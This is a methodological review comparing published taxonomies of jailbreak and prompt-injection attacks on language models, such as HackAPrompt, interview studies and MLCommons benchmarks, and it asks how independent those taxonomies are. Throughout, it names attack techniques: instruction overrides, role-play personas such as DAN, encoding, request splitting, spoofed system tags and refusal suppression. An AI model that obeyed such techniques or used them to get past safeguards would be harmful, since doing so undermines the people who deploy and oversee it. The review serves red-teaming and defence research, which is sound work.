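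Inie and colleagues argue that later work confirms their taxonomy, and they give three examples. One matches their Persuasion & manipulation with the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues, which is reasonable because both include the gradual build-up of requests. Another matches their Language group with the "orthographic techniques" of Rao and colleagues, who sort jailbreaks by linguistic level. This match is weaker because orthographic techniques change spelling or encoding, while the Language group also includes orders to ignore instructions, which Rao and colleagues place at the level of meaning.

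The claim also leaves out Socratic questioning, Scattershot and Meta-prompting, which have no counterparts in the other three lists.

### Strategies that only some lists contain

**Forced output formats** are the strongest candidate for a recurring strategy. HackAPrompt has several techniques for them, and Giarrusso and colleagues include required openings in their Goal-Conflicting family. Liu and colleagues' Text Continuation matches only partly, because it includes requests to finish a story as well as answers that the attacker has already begun. Outside the four lists, the strategy appears as "response prefix" in Tensor Trust and as several tactics in WildTeaming's chat logs. Damianakis and Psounis report that Wei and colleagues also built most of the 30 test attacks in their 2023 paper from forced outputs and obfuscation. By contrast, almost all the prompts in Liu and colleagues' paper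 from the same year relied on pretending.

**Splitting a request** into parts appears in HackAPrompt and in Giarrusso and colleagues, but not in the other two lists. It looks more common in a wider search, where Damianakis and Psounis record "payload splitting" by name in HackAPrompt, Kang and colleagues, Rossi and colleagues, CyberSecEval and Attack Atlas, a 2024 classification of single-message attacks. The technique is unusually consistent across these lists, except that Rossi and colleagues' version spreads the parts over several prompts. The studies agree much less on how to classify it. HackAPrompt connects it with Task Deflection, Giarrusso and colleagues treat it as cognitive overload, and Damianakis and Psounis class it as obfuscation.

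**Overloading the context** is only a partial match across the lists. The names are similar and both descriptions suggest padding, but the purposes differ. HackAPrompt's Context Overflow uses padding to cut the answer short, while the long prompts in Giarrusso and colleagues' list strain the model's attention. Damianakis and Psounis do place HackAPrompt's version under a technique called overload.

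**Data poisoning** is a single strategy only in Giarrusso and colleagues' list, but the techniques it groups together seem to appear in other lists too. HackAPrompt's Few Shot covers the use of bad examples, and its Virtualization covers some of the gradual escalation. The interviewees' Escalating also covers the build-up of requests. One interviewee began by asking how to get more paper clips and kept raising the quantity until the model described converting all the matter on Earth.

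**Regenerating answers** appears only in the interview study, under Scattershot. One interviewee valued starting a new conversation because earlier text constrains the model, so that once it has put werewolves in a story, you have to undo until they are gone. Another noted that some people regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic results and call the model 12 per cent toxic. Damianakis and Psounis have no category for regenerating, since they classify only the text of an attack.

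**Socratic questioning** also appears only in the interviews. The questions point to a group through a nationality, a religious symbol or a historic place, without using slurs. A simpler version asks for a story about a violent criminal and checks whom the model describes. The category combines a way of asking with a particular harm, bias. Giarrusso and colleagues also cover bias, since two of their students' tasks were gender bias and ethnic bias, but they record it as a goal. Apart from the harm, the strategy is to make a request through hints, which Damianakis and Psounis could place under indirect phrasing or allusion.

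### Six classes for 44 lists

Damianakis and Psounis made a far larger comparison, using their own six classes as the common reference. They derived these classes by holding the attacker's request fixed, for example that an email assistant should send meeting notes to an outside address, and asking what else in the text the attacker could change. They describe a model as making six decisions about an instruction: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation and chooses a form of response. They call this a simplified account of models' behavior, not of their internal workings.

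Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class.

| Class | Part that the attacker changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Plain commands, overrides, emphasis, a step added to the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitation system tags, invented conversation turns, counterfeit tool results |
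| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Encoding, misspelling, other languages, split requests |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Authority, emotion, urgency, pretexts |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Personas, simulations, fiction, games |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Required openings, bans on refusing, fixed formats |

They read every taxonomy, standard and labelling scheme they could find from 2022 to September 2026 and copied out the categories of 44. Of those 1,488 categories, 779 fit at least one of the six classes, and none required a seventh. The other 709 divide attacks by other features, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery route, the stage of the attack or the kind of access to the model.

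Every scheme includes methods for building attacks, but Damianakis and Psounis found no two that divided these methods in the same way. HackAPrompt lists 29 techniques, while Open-Prompt-Injection lists five. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues puts most handwritten attacks into one category, "manual template".

The schemes also differ in which strategies they cover. Damianakis and Psounis list 29 of them in a summary table, and only eight of these have a category for structural spoofing, in which the attacker imitates formatting that the model trusts. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has one, but NIST and the security organisation OWASP do not. Yet about three quarters of the emails that Damianakis and Psounis sampled from LLMail-Inject used structural spoofing.

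A comparison of the four lists can easily miss such a category if it covers only strategies. HackAPrompt has Context Termination, but the nearest equivalent in the interview study, stop sequences, is listed as a technique.

Damianakis and Psounis say in their main text that HackAPrompt has no social engineering class, but their appendix finds social engineering in one of two readings of Virtualization, where the attacker wins a small concession before asking for more. The two statements are compatible, since a list can touch on social engineering without having a category for it. The key to their summary table has a middle mark for classes that appear only in examples or as one option among several, which describes social engineering in HackAPrompt. Whether HackAPrompt includes persuasion therefore depends on whether a reader counts every trace or only named categories.

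### Could a seventh class have appeared?

The finding that six classes were enough depends heavily on the rules for using them. Damianakis and Psounis both devised the classes and sorted the categories into them, but a neutral person following the same rules might well have reached the same result.

Every injection gives an instruction, and a text that passes none of the tests for the other classes counts as instruction manipulation, so no injection can fall outside the six classes. An attack that worked in a completely new way would enter the data as a plain command unless somebody noticed what made it work.

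Damianakis and Psounis can also handle a poor fit by assigning it to an axis that their taxonomy leaves out, such as goals or delivery. Most of these exclusions are easy to accept, such as treating the eight prohibited uses from Liu and colleagues as goals. Their treatment of attacks that escalate over several messages is harder to accept. They treat the growing commitment as social engineering and the sequence of messages as delivery. If the sequence itself makes the attack work, this splits one mechanism between a class and an excluded axis.

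A new class also has to pass four tests. It must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, not be describable as a technique of an existing class, appear in at least three independent sources, and require a different kind of defence. A candidate that fails either of the first two becomes a technique or a narrower form of one. These rules are sensible for keeping a taxonomy stable, but they mean most new attacks will be added to existing classes.

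All 779 categories would probably also fit into just two classes, changes to what the text asks or claims and changes to how it looks. The survey is therefore better evidence that the six classes are broad enough than that there should be six. Damianakis and Psounis admit that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, though it would lose the difference between giving a reason and changing the situation. They argue against merging because an attacker can change each part while leaving the other five alone. For example, an attacker can claim authority in ordinary prose or by imitating a system tag.

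They give three reasons for choosing six and say that none relies on their labels. That is true of the labels they gave to attack texts, but one reason is the survey, which relies on how they placed other people's categories. They are more cautious in discussing limitations, where they call the survey evidence, not proof. They also released the mapping as data, so other researchers can challenge individual placements.

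Few-shot attacks, which give the model examples to copy, have their own category in HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust, CyberSecEval, Attack Atlas and the list by Rao and colleagues. They recur by name more often than many strategies that have their own class in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis instead split few-shot attacks between two classes, counting examples without speaker labels as instruction manipulation and examples laid out as a conversation as structural spoofing.

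This division comes from asking which part of the text changes. If the question were instead what makes the model comply, one could argue that both versions exploit its tendency to copy a pattern, which would be a separate mechanism. Testing this would take an experiment that removes the speaker labels. If the success rate barely changed, the case for separating the two versions would be weak.

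## How independent were these studies of one another?

Role play appears in all four of the lists compared earlier, but that is strong evidence only if the teams found it separately.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called something robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it give the same result. Someone who sees a table and also touches it has better evidence that it is there than someone who looks twice, because an illusion that affects sight would rarely affect touch as well.

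Studies are independent, in the sense used here, if their methods would fail in different ways. Two teams that have never met can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty assumption. Wimsatt called the resulting agreement pseudo-robustness. His example was a set of mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups. The models all implied that group selection could hardly matter in nature, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak.

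### What a second find is worth

Suppose a team has a 0.9 probability of finding a category if the category is robust, and a 0.3 probability if it is only an accident of the team's data or habits. A find is then three times as likely if the category is robust, so it multiplies the odds that the category is robust by 3. A find by a second, independent team multiplies the odds by 3 again, for a total factor of 9.

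Now suppose the second team copies the category from the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise looks for itself. It will report a robust category with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and an accidental one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Its report therefore multiplies the odds that the category is robust by only 0.98 / 0.86 ≈ 1.14, and the two teams' reports together multiply them by about 3.4.

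| Chance that the second team copies | Odds multiplied by, after both finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 |

If the category starts with even odds of being robust, one find raises its chance to 75 per cent. A second find raises it to 90 per cent if the second team worked independently, but only to 77 per cent if that team probably copied the first. Nine probable copiers would add as much evidence as one independent team.

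Two teams' findings can also be dependent when neither team has read the other's work. Suppose an accidental category exists only when some prompt becomes a fad on the forums, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that every team collecting from the forums then sees it. Two finds now multiply the odds by 0.81/0.3, or 2.7, slightly less than one find does. The second find adds no evidence because the second team would have seen the fad too.

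Leaving out a category is stronger evidence against it when the team knew of an earlier list that included it. In the copying example, the second team omits a robust category with probability 0.02 and an accidental one with probability 0.14, so an omission is 7 times as likely if the category is accidental. HackAPrompt's organisers had read about Sudo Mode and Superior Model in the list of Liu and colleagues, but their 29 techniques include no claim to a privileged mode. This is evidence against the category, though probably much weaker than 7 to 1, because their contestants had to make a model print a harmless phrase and so had less use for a mode that lifts content rules.

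### What the lists took from one another

Schulhoff and colleagues call their list the first data-driven ontology of prompt hacking, but they name six earlier papers as sources. Two of these, the paper with the ten jailbreak patterns and the paper on the HouYi attack, share several authors. The others are by Rao and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, Perez and Ribeiro, and Greshake and colleagues, who described indirect prompt injection in 2023. Schulhoff and colleagues also credit five techniques, including Refusal Suppression and Prefix Injection, to a seventh source, Wei and colleagues.

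Giarrusso and colleagues match six of their seven families with ideas from earlier work on jailbreaks. For the seventh, Data Poisoning, they cite only studies of a particular attack. Some of the matches look hasty. They credit "attention shifting" to Yu and colleagues, although it is one of the types Liu and colleagues list, and they credit "character-level encoding" to Liu and colleagues, whose ten patterns include none by that name.

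HackAPrompt's list and the list by Giarrusso and colleagues match closely on four strategies: role play, encoding, dictating the form of the answer, and splitting the request. Both teams cite Rao and Kang for role play and encoding, Wei for dictating the form, and Kang for splitting. Because the matches share these sources, they are weak evidence that the two teams observed the same strategies independently.

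Liu and colleagues had fewer lists to draw on, and they say no taxonomy of jailbreak methods existed when they began. But they took their first eight patterns from the Learn Prompting guide, and later copies of the guide show how much this may have shaped their taxonomy. The English version has headings for Character Roleplay and Assumed Responsibility, and a Chinese version has Superior Model, Sudo Mode and Simulate Jailbreaking.

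Those five patterns account for 146 of the 156 labels (94 per cent) that Liu and colleagues gave to their prompts. Someone could have revised the guide after their paper appeared, but its text describes ChatGPT as of 4 February 2023, a week before they began collecting prompts. The largest categories in their list therefore probably had names before they read any prompts. Role play may still be a robust category, since whoever wrote the guide presumably saw it in real attacks, but then much of the credit for finding it belongs to that writer.

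HackAPrompt is also connected to the same guide, Learn Prompting. Sander Schulhoff, the HackAPrompt paper's first author, is the named author of the guide's chapter on role play (Schulhoff, in *Pretending*), and the paper cites the guide for techniques such as Fill in the Blank. Some of the ideas his team took from the patterns of Liu and colleagues had therefore come from his own guide.

### Attackers who learned from each other

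Some of the lists draw on the same attackers as well as the same papers. The interviewee who told Inie and colleagues that perhaps a dozen people were active on Twitter said they met in group chats where, as in improvised comedy, they would "mess around with the same idea over and over". Another interviewee was anxious not to take credit for a blog post on jailbreaks, because most of its examples came from other people.

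Professionals used the same sources. Members of one company's red team said they had begun with an academic framework, then started over and built up a set of tools as everyone on Twitter was doing. Attackers mostly shared results as screenshots scattered across several platforms, so a trick could spread widely without its inventor's name attached.

The participants whom Inie and colleagues thank by name include Ian Ribeiro and Kai Greshake, who also wrote some of the six publications that HackAPrompt's organisers used. Ribeiro's 2022 paper with Perez is titled *Ignore Previous Prompt*, so the close match between the interview study and HackAPrompt on overriding instructions may come from one small group of people.

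Public collections spread the same prompts further. Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both used prompts from Jailbreak Chat, and JailbreakLens got prompts from it second-hand. HackAPrompt's organisers put text from the site into the instructions for their eighth challenge, so every contestant who tried it could read descriptions of an amoral computer and a persona with unlimited powers. They also held office hours on Learn Prompting's Discord server, which had more than 20,000 members.

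Contests give rivals a reason to keep their methods secret, but HackAPrompt's leaderboard gave some of them away. When one team submitted a solution of about 4,040 tokens, a member of the second-placed team guessed from its length that it was padding the prompt to cut the answer short. He had his own version within a couple of hours, so the two teams did not discover this attack, Context Overflow, independently.

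Chinese text is a better example of independent discovery. In the ninth challenge, the one with the backslashes, the first-placed and third-placed teams both used Chinese, and both reported finding it by trial and error. The first-placed team had noticed that the model misread alphabetic languages, so they looked for a language whose characters stand for words or parts of words. Nothing in either report suggests that one team copied the other. But both teams faced the same obstacle, so their agreement mainly shows that Chinese was a good way around it.

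The estimate of a dozen people also covers only one winter on one website. By the following summer, HackAPrompt had drawn contestants from over 50 countries. Shared habits would be less of a concern in this larger group if its members had learned separately, but many could have learned from the same guide.

### The same models in the same months

Three of the four lists compared earlier come from attacks made or collected within about seven months. Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, Liu and colleagues collected prompts from February to April, and HackAPrompt ran in May and June. The attackers mainly targeted OpenAI's models, so any peculiarity in how those models refused requests could have shaped all three lists, even if the analysts worked separately.

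Schulhoff and colleagues tested how far attacks depended on the model. They took prompts that had succeeded against any of their three contest models and ran them on all three, as well as on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Prompts carried over to other models, but not consistently. Prompts written for GPT-3 worked better on GPT-4 than prompts written for ChatGPT did, possibly because OpenAI had already defended GPT-4 against attacks it had seen on ChatGPT.

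Prompts written for ChatGPT also did badly on ChatGPT itself, because the team had to use a newer version of the model. The same prompt could succeed one month and fail the next. This test covered only single prompts, and a strategy can still work after one wording of it fails. But the result gives some reason to expect that analysts working with the same models a year later would have collected different examples.

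One interviewee had heard that the classic form of prompt injection didn't work on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether the technique would prove to have lasted only from early to late 2022. But contestants in LLMail-Inject were still succeeding with prompt injection in 2025.

Giarrusso and colleagues had the most distinct data, from students attacking an Italian model mostly in Italian. But their list is a weaker check on the English-language lists from 2023 than it could have been, because they labelled the conversations with a taxonomy drawn largely from those lists, and some of the students used the public DAN template.

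Two teams seem to have noticed the same small technique separately, though they put it in different families. Giarrusso and colleagues observed that typing a request in capitals can make a model more compliant, and named this Typographical Authority Simulation without citing an earlier source. The interview study includes a technique called Capitalizing, but Giarrusso and colleagues don't cite that study.

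### Tools that return their own ingredients

*Adaptive Instruction Composition* (2026) studies automated red teaming, in which software writes the attacks. It finds families of tactics that resemble those in WildTeaming, the study of chat logs from people who had not been asked to attack a model. The resemblance was almost guaranteed because the software composes its attacks from WildTeaming's tactics, so it adds little independent confirmation.

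In terms of the earlier example, this is close to copying with probability 1. The study can show which tactics still work and which combine well, but not whether someone without WildTeaming's list would have divided attacks the same way. A fairer test would give the software only a goal and a target model, then have analysts who hadn't seen the list sort the attacks it wrote.

A less obvious link between the studies is their use of language models to label attacks. WildTeaming and HackAPrompt both used GPT-4, and later studies used newer OpenAI models. If these models share a tendency, such as labelling any invented character "role play", it will appear in every collection they label. Newer models may also have been trained on the published taxonomies, so they could return categories from one even without a codebook.

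Attackers use the same tools. HackAPrompt's winning team consulted ChatGPT and Claude while trying to solve the ninth challenge, although the question they asked did not help. Two attackers who ask the same chatbot for ideas may get the same idea.

### Who drew on whom

The table shows what each team started from when it made its categories, and where its attacks came from.

| List | Starting point for the categories | Source of the attacks |
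|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Recorded interviews | 28 people, mostly active posters and people they recommended |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight patterns from Learn Prompting | Jailbreak Chat |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Liu, HouYi, Rao, Kang, Perez and Ribeiro, Greshake, Wei, Learn Prompting, contest entries | More than 2,800 contestants |
| Yu and colleagues | The collected prompts | Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit, Discord |
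| Feng and colleagues | The collected prompts, beside Liu's ten patterns | The 78 prompts chosen by Liu |
| Zeng and colleagues | Social science research on persuasion | Requests reworded by a model |
| WildTeaming | About 200 logged prompts, then GPT-4 | Two collections of chat logs |
| *Adaptive Instruction Composition* | WildTeaming's tactics | Software that combines those tactics |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Liu, Yu, Zeng, Rao, Kang, Wei, Perez and Ribeiro, Schulhoff, contest conversations | 48 students in Rome |

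Among the four lists compared earlier, three pairs are directly linked, because HackAPrompt drew on Liu and colleagues, and Giarrusso and colleagues drew on both. The three unlinked pairs all include the interview study. The linked pairs overlap about as much as the unlinked ones, which suggests that citation did not produce most of the agreement. The average Jaccard index is 0.30 for the linked pairs and 0.31 for the unlinked pairs when only close matches count, and 0.60 and 0.59 when partial matches count as well.

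This result is weaker than it looks, because a small difference wouldn't show up with only six pairs and twelve broad strategies. The interview study is also linked to the other lists through its participants, so the comparison isn't really between dependent and independent pairs. But the result suggests that a study with a long list of sources hasn't necessarily copied them wholesale. HackAPrompt's list closely matches the ten patterns on only two strategies, even though its team had read them.

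Persuasion came from two clearly different sources. Zeng and colleagues took it from social science, while Inie and colleagues heard about it from attackers, so neither team needed the other's list. But Zeng and colleagues set out to test persuasion, so their study shows that it works on models and can't count as a second discovery of it among attacks that people were already making.

### The pair closest to independent

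The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Inie and colleagues appear to be the most independent of those that address the same question. They share no authors, and Liu and colleagues read finished prompts while Inie and colleagues interviewed attackers about what they were doing. Inie and colleagues mention this difference in data when they call the two sets of categories comparable.

The timing also supports independence. The interviews ended before the first prompt in the other collection, so no interviewee could have been repeating the ten patterns from the paper. Liu and colleagues published in May 2023 and knew of no earlier taxonomy.

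It is less clear when Inie and colleagues settled their categories. In grounded theory, analysis begins with the first interview, so they probably started tagging in December 2022, but they don't date any of the four rounds of coding. They named the strategies later, while combining the tags. The published version, from December 2024, discusses the list by Liu and colleagues, so the team had read it by then.

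Their list of first-round tags includes "strategy: distraction", "strategy: fictional environment", "characters" and "tool: dan", but no tag for role play. The team therefore had the material for a role-play category from the beginning, but settled on the name and boundaries of Roleplaying later, possibly after seeing other lists.

The two lists match closely on two strategies, role play and disguising the request as another task. That gives a Jaccard index of 0.25, or 0.60 if partial matches count. The role-play match is weaker evidence of independent agreement. Liu and colleagues took the category from the Learn Prompting guide, which took its examples from Twitter users, and Inie and colleagues recruited from much the same circles. Six of the people the guide credits are not among the participants Inie and colleagues thank by name, though some participants stayed anonymous. DAN, a popular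 template, also appears in both datasets and accounts for part of the match.

Disguised tasks are better evidence. The two teams named the strategy differently, so neither seems to have borrowed the other's name. The interview team created its tag in the first round of coding, and the strategy doesn't depend on a template as famous as DAN. The evidence is limited, though, because only 5 of the 78 posted prompts used the strategy.

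An early document might show how much of the interview team's list was finished before May 2023. Inie and colleagues say they wrote down their first hypotheses and findings during the interviews, and they cite *Structured LLM Red Teaming*, which one of them, Leon Derczynski, published in 2023. The reference doesn't include a month. If the document came out before the paper by Liu and colleagues and already contained the strategies, the interview team can't have taken them from that paper.

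## Why do the lists differ where they differ?

Two lists may differ because their makers disagree about attacks or because they set out to answer different questions. If the questions differ, a mismatch is not evidence against either list. Teams also differ in which attacks they include, what they can learn from their data, and how many labels they give each attack. Any of these differences can produce a mismatch even when the categories in both lists are sound.

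### Three questions about one attack

Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, sort jailbreaks by linguistic level, borrowing the levels at which linguists describe a sentence:

- **Orthographic** techniques change the script or encoding of the text, as Base64 does.
- **Lexical** techniques depend on particular words or strings, such as the nonsense strings that search programs find.
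- **Morpho-syntactic** techniques use the structure of a sentence, for instance by leaving it unfinished so that the model has to complete it.
- **Semantic** techniques rely on literal meaning, as an order to ignore earlier instructions does.
- **Pragmatic** techniques rely on meaning in context, and include role play, pleading and passing one task off as another.

Rao and colleagues classify the attacker's aim separately, as leaking information, generating content the developer doesn't want, or making the system do its job badly. They believe their five levels cover every attack by someone who can't see the model's parameters, because they derived the levels from first principles. They don't claim this for the narrower techniques, which come from attacks they observed.

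*Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that safety training fails to stop an attack. In "competing objectives", the attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by dictating an agreeable opening for the answer. In "mismatched generalization", the model has an ability that its safety training never covered, such as reading Base64. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same two categories and adds one for lack of robustness and one for attacks that combine several failures.

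Zeng and colleagues instead asked which of the ways people influence one another also work on a model, so their list leaves out attacks that wouldn't make sense between two people.

The table shows where four attacks fall under all three schemes, starting with the grandmother request. Rao and colleagues didn't classify that request, but it fits their description of tricking a model by providing a situation that seems to warrant the answer.

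| Attack | Linguistic level (Rao) | Failure of training (Wei) | Persuasion technique (Zeng) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother request | Pragmatic | Competing objectives, probably | Emotional appeal |
| Request in Base64 | Orthographic | Mismatched generalization | None |
| Dictated opening words | Morpho-syntactic | Competing objectives | None |
| Ban on refusing | Semantic | Competing objectives | None |

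The three labels for the grandmother request can all be correct. "Emotional appeal" describes what the grieving user is doing, "pragmatic" describes the level of language at which the trick works, and "competing objectives" is a theory about why the model complies.

That theory is the hardest of the three to check. Someone could argue that safety training rarely included bedtime stories, which would make the request a case of mismatched generalization. Rereading the prompt won't settle this, because the answer depends on how the model was trained. The answer can also change from one model to the next. If a developer trains a new model to refuse harmful requests in Base64, the mismatch disappears for that model, but the text is still orthographic.

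Matching categories across these schemes would therefore be misleading even where it seemed to work. The last two rows show that Wei's "mismatched generalization" covers attacks that Rao and colleagues place at two linguistic levels, so it is not another name for "orthographic", even though Base64 fits both.

Rao and colleagues refiled Wei's attacks under their own levels. Most went to the orthographic or the pragmatic level, and two, called "poems" and "style injection", went to both. Their rules allow this overlap, but it suggests that the levels are hard to separate. An encoded request still has to mean something once the model decodes it, so Rao and colleagues call an attack semantic only if meaning plays the most important part, which another reader could judge differently.

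### Where two teams asked the same question

MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, present the taxonomy behind version 0.7 of its jailbreak tests. They classify an attack by how the prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the harm it aims to cause. This is close to Damianakis and Psounis's question of how the attacker builds the text.

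Version 0.7 has four families:

- **Perturbation** changes the surface of a request and keeps its meaning, through misspelling, paraphrase or strings that search programs find.
- **Encoding Abuse** hides a request in an encoding, in invisible characters or in a wrapper such as a data format.
- **Overt Carriers** are open attempts to remove the rules, either by a direct override or through a role-play template.
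- **Composition & Ordering** relies on arrangement, such as a harmless frame around a harmful core, or fragments for the model to reassemble.

Some of the differences between Maple and colleagues' families and the six classes of Damianakis and Psounis follow from scope. Maple and colleagues cover only single messages, so their families can't include escalation over a conversation. They also exclude indirect injection and attacks that work across languages. Excluding cross-language attacks is odd, because one of their six requirements lists translation among the kinds of attack that a benchmark should cover. Since translation was out of scope, its absence from their families is no reason to doubt that it is a strategy.

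Other differences remain after allowing for scope. The next table includes Rao and colleagues for comparison, although they asked a slightly different question.

| Technique | Rao and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore instructions | Semantic | Instruction manipulation | Overt Carriers |
| Persona without rules | Pragmatic | Scenario framing | Overt Carriers |
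| Request split into parts | Orthographic | Obfuscation | Composition & Ordering |
| String found by a search program | Lexical | Obfuscation | Perturbation |

Maple and colleagues group overrides with personas but separate split requests from machine-found strings, and Damianakis and Psounis do the opposite. Both lists sort the same attacks, so one grouping must be less useful than the other.

Damianakis and Psounis accept a new class only if it needs a different kind of defence, and Maple and colleagues classify by mechanism partly so that their categories match ways of fixing a model. An experiment on defences could therefore help decide whether direct overrides and personas belong in one family. One could train a model to resist direct overrides and then test whether it also resists personas. If it did, a single family would make sense.

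*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark's first full run, which tested eight openly available models with 264 harmful requests, first as written and then rewritten as attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. Role-play templates and wrappers were the two most effective categories, and direct overrides were not among them. That slightly supports separating the two halves of Overt Carriers. But the benchmark used only twelve attacks for eight categories and left one of them out of the results, so a category's rank may depend on one or two attacks.

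### What prompts, interviews and contests can show

Analysts who interview attackers can learn their intentions, which analysts who read only finished prompts have to infer from the wording. For example, Rao and colleagues class a technique called Instruction Repetition as pragmatic, because repeating a request makes the attacker seem to plead or insist. HackAPrompt's list has a technique of the same name, but defines it as giving an instruction several times. The text alone doesn't show whether an attacker was pleading or had noticed that repetition worked, but an interviewer could have asked.

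Interviews have the opposite weakness, because an attacker's explanation may have little to do with why the attack worked.

A contest's goal can also affect which strategies attackers use. Inie and colleagues remark that this may have happened in HackAPrompt, where the goal was to make a model print a fixed phrase. This is plausible, because attackers do not have to persuade a model that printing "I have been PWNED" is acceptable. The hard part is getting the exact words out of an application built for something else, which favours overrides, separators and tricks for cutting the answer short.

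Rao and colleagues class printing a target phrase as "goal hijacking", a form of degrading the system's performance, and found that almost all the models they tested were most vulnerable to attacks with that aim. They expected this because it is easy to make a system do its job badly. A technique that works in HackAPrompt may therefore fail when the target is a harmful answer, and the contestants may never have thought of some techniques that harmful answers require.

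The contest run by Giarrusso and colleagues is consistent with this. Several of the students' goals were harmful, and persuasion was common among their attacks, while HackAPrompt's list has no category for it. But the students also attacked a different model in a different language, and the analysts had read Zeng's work on persuasion, so the goals alone may not explain the difference.

### Obfuscation in a contest and in benchmarks

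A technique's frequency can differ between sources even when a single team labels them all with one codebook. Damianakis and Psounis labelled attack templates from several sources and found obfuscation in 69 per cent of those sampled from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant, but in 5 per cent of those from curated benchmarks. Someone building a taxonomy from the benchmarks might therefore have treated obfuscation as a minor technique, although it would have been hard to miss in the contest data.

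The two percentages come from very different kinds of collection. Damianakis and Psounis combined twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They removed exact duplicates and, where the text allowed it, separated the reusable template from the request it carried. The corpus includes the templates that benchmark makers chose, along with every distinct submission to a contest. Only about 2 per cent of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other contest achieved their objective.

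The 69 per cent therefore mainly measures what contestants tried. If the sample resembles the full set of submissions, the figure could be that high even if no successful email used obfuscation. A contestant who sends 300 slightly different versions of one disguised email can also contribute as many as 300 submissions, while a benchmark's author usually has no reason to include more than a few versions of the same idea.

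The attackers also faced different obstacles. Contestants in LLMail-Inject knew that a classifier or a second language model might be checking their emails, so they had reason to hide the instruction. A benchmark author testing whether an undefended assistant will follow a planted instruction can write the instruction plainly.

Either percentage could mislead someone about how common obfuscation is in general, and the low one may partly reflect a habit of favoring familiar attacks. Maple and colleagues complain that well-known styles, such as role-play templates, dominate informal collections of jailbreaks, while encoding attacks may be underrepresented. For a taxonomy, what matters is that the same test found some obfuscation in both collections. The gap between the percentages is a good reason to distrust rankings of categories by size, but not to doubt the category itself.

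### One label or several

Version 0.7 requires every attack to belong to exactly one leaf, the narrowest level of the taxonomy. The taxonomy has four families, divided into eight categories and then 17 leaves. MLCommons (2026) complains that different organisations currently test different sets of attacks without saying so, and presents the one-leaf rule as part of the remedy.

Maple and colleagues give several arguments for the rule. If categories overlap, one prompt can count toward two of them, so a benchmark appears to cover more than it does. Annotators are also more likely to disagree when a prompt fits several categories. A category's success rate is hard to interpret if the same successes count elsewhere, and comparisons between releases become unreliable. To satisfy the rule, they revised their taxonomy until every attack they had collected fitted exactly one leaf.

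Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, reviewed 272 studies and chose the opposite rule, giving each attack method every label that applies because a single dominant label would hide the combinations. They label published methods rather than individual prompts. The labels come from several axes, so a method can have one for how it disguises a request, another for how a program searches for good wording, and another for the weakness it exploits.

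A composite attack from Rao and colleagues can test the two rules. The prompt tells the model to forget its instructions, casts it as a murderer talking to a victim, and breaks off mid-sentence for the model to finish. They give it three technique labels: direct instruction, cognitive hacking and text completion.

Under version 0.7, the first two parts both belong to Overt Carriers, so the family is easy to choose. Choosing the leaf is harder because an annotator has to decide whether the override or the persona is dominant. If neither clearly is, the attack can't be classified, since Maple and colleagues leave such combinations for a later version.

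Under Hong and colleagues' rules, the prompt would probably count as Intent Concealment, which covers narratives, and as an attack on Behavior Vulnerabilities, which include models' susceptibility to role play. This is also imperfect, because both labels may refer to the same persona, once as something the text does and once as a weakness in the model. The two labels would then make one technique, described on two axes, look like a combination of techniques.

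An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that, of 100 attacks, 40 use only a persona, 20 use only an override and 40 use both. Attacks that use one technique succeed 10 per cent of the time, and those that use both succeed 30 per cent of the time.

| Rule for attacks with both | Role play | Override | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona counts as dominant | 80 attacks, 20% succeed | 20 attacks, 10% succeed | – |
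| Override counts as dominant | 40 attacks, 10% succeed | 60 attacks, 23% succeed | – |
| Leave them out | 40 attacks, 10% succeed | 20 attacks, 10% succeed | – |
| Separate mixed category | 40 attacks, 10% succeed | 20 attacks, 10% succeed | 40 attacks, 30% succeed |
| Both labels | 80 attacks, 20% succeed | 60 attacks, 23% succeed | – |

Two teams that follow the single-label rule can agree on what every prompt contains and still report opposite results. Role play is more common and twice as effective as the override in the first row, and the reverse is true in the second. The rule makes results comparable only if all the annotators also use the same method to decide which technique dominates.

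The last row also has a problem, because the totals add up to 140 and both techniques look about twice as effective as they are on their own. But each attack keeps its labels, so a reader can separate the 40 combined attacks and find the 30 per cent. The mixed category, which Yu and colleagues and the domain-based taxonomy both use, shows the combined effect directly but not which techniques were combined. With six techniques instead of two, it would lump together 15 possible pairs.

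The claim that overlap weakens agreement between annotators also looks too strong. Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels and still report close agreement, although one of the annotators wrote the codebook. It may be easier to answer a fixed series of yes-or-no questions consistently than to decide which technique matters most.

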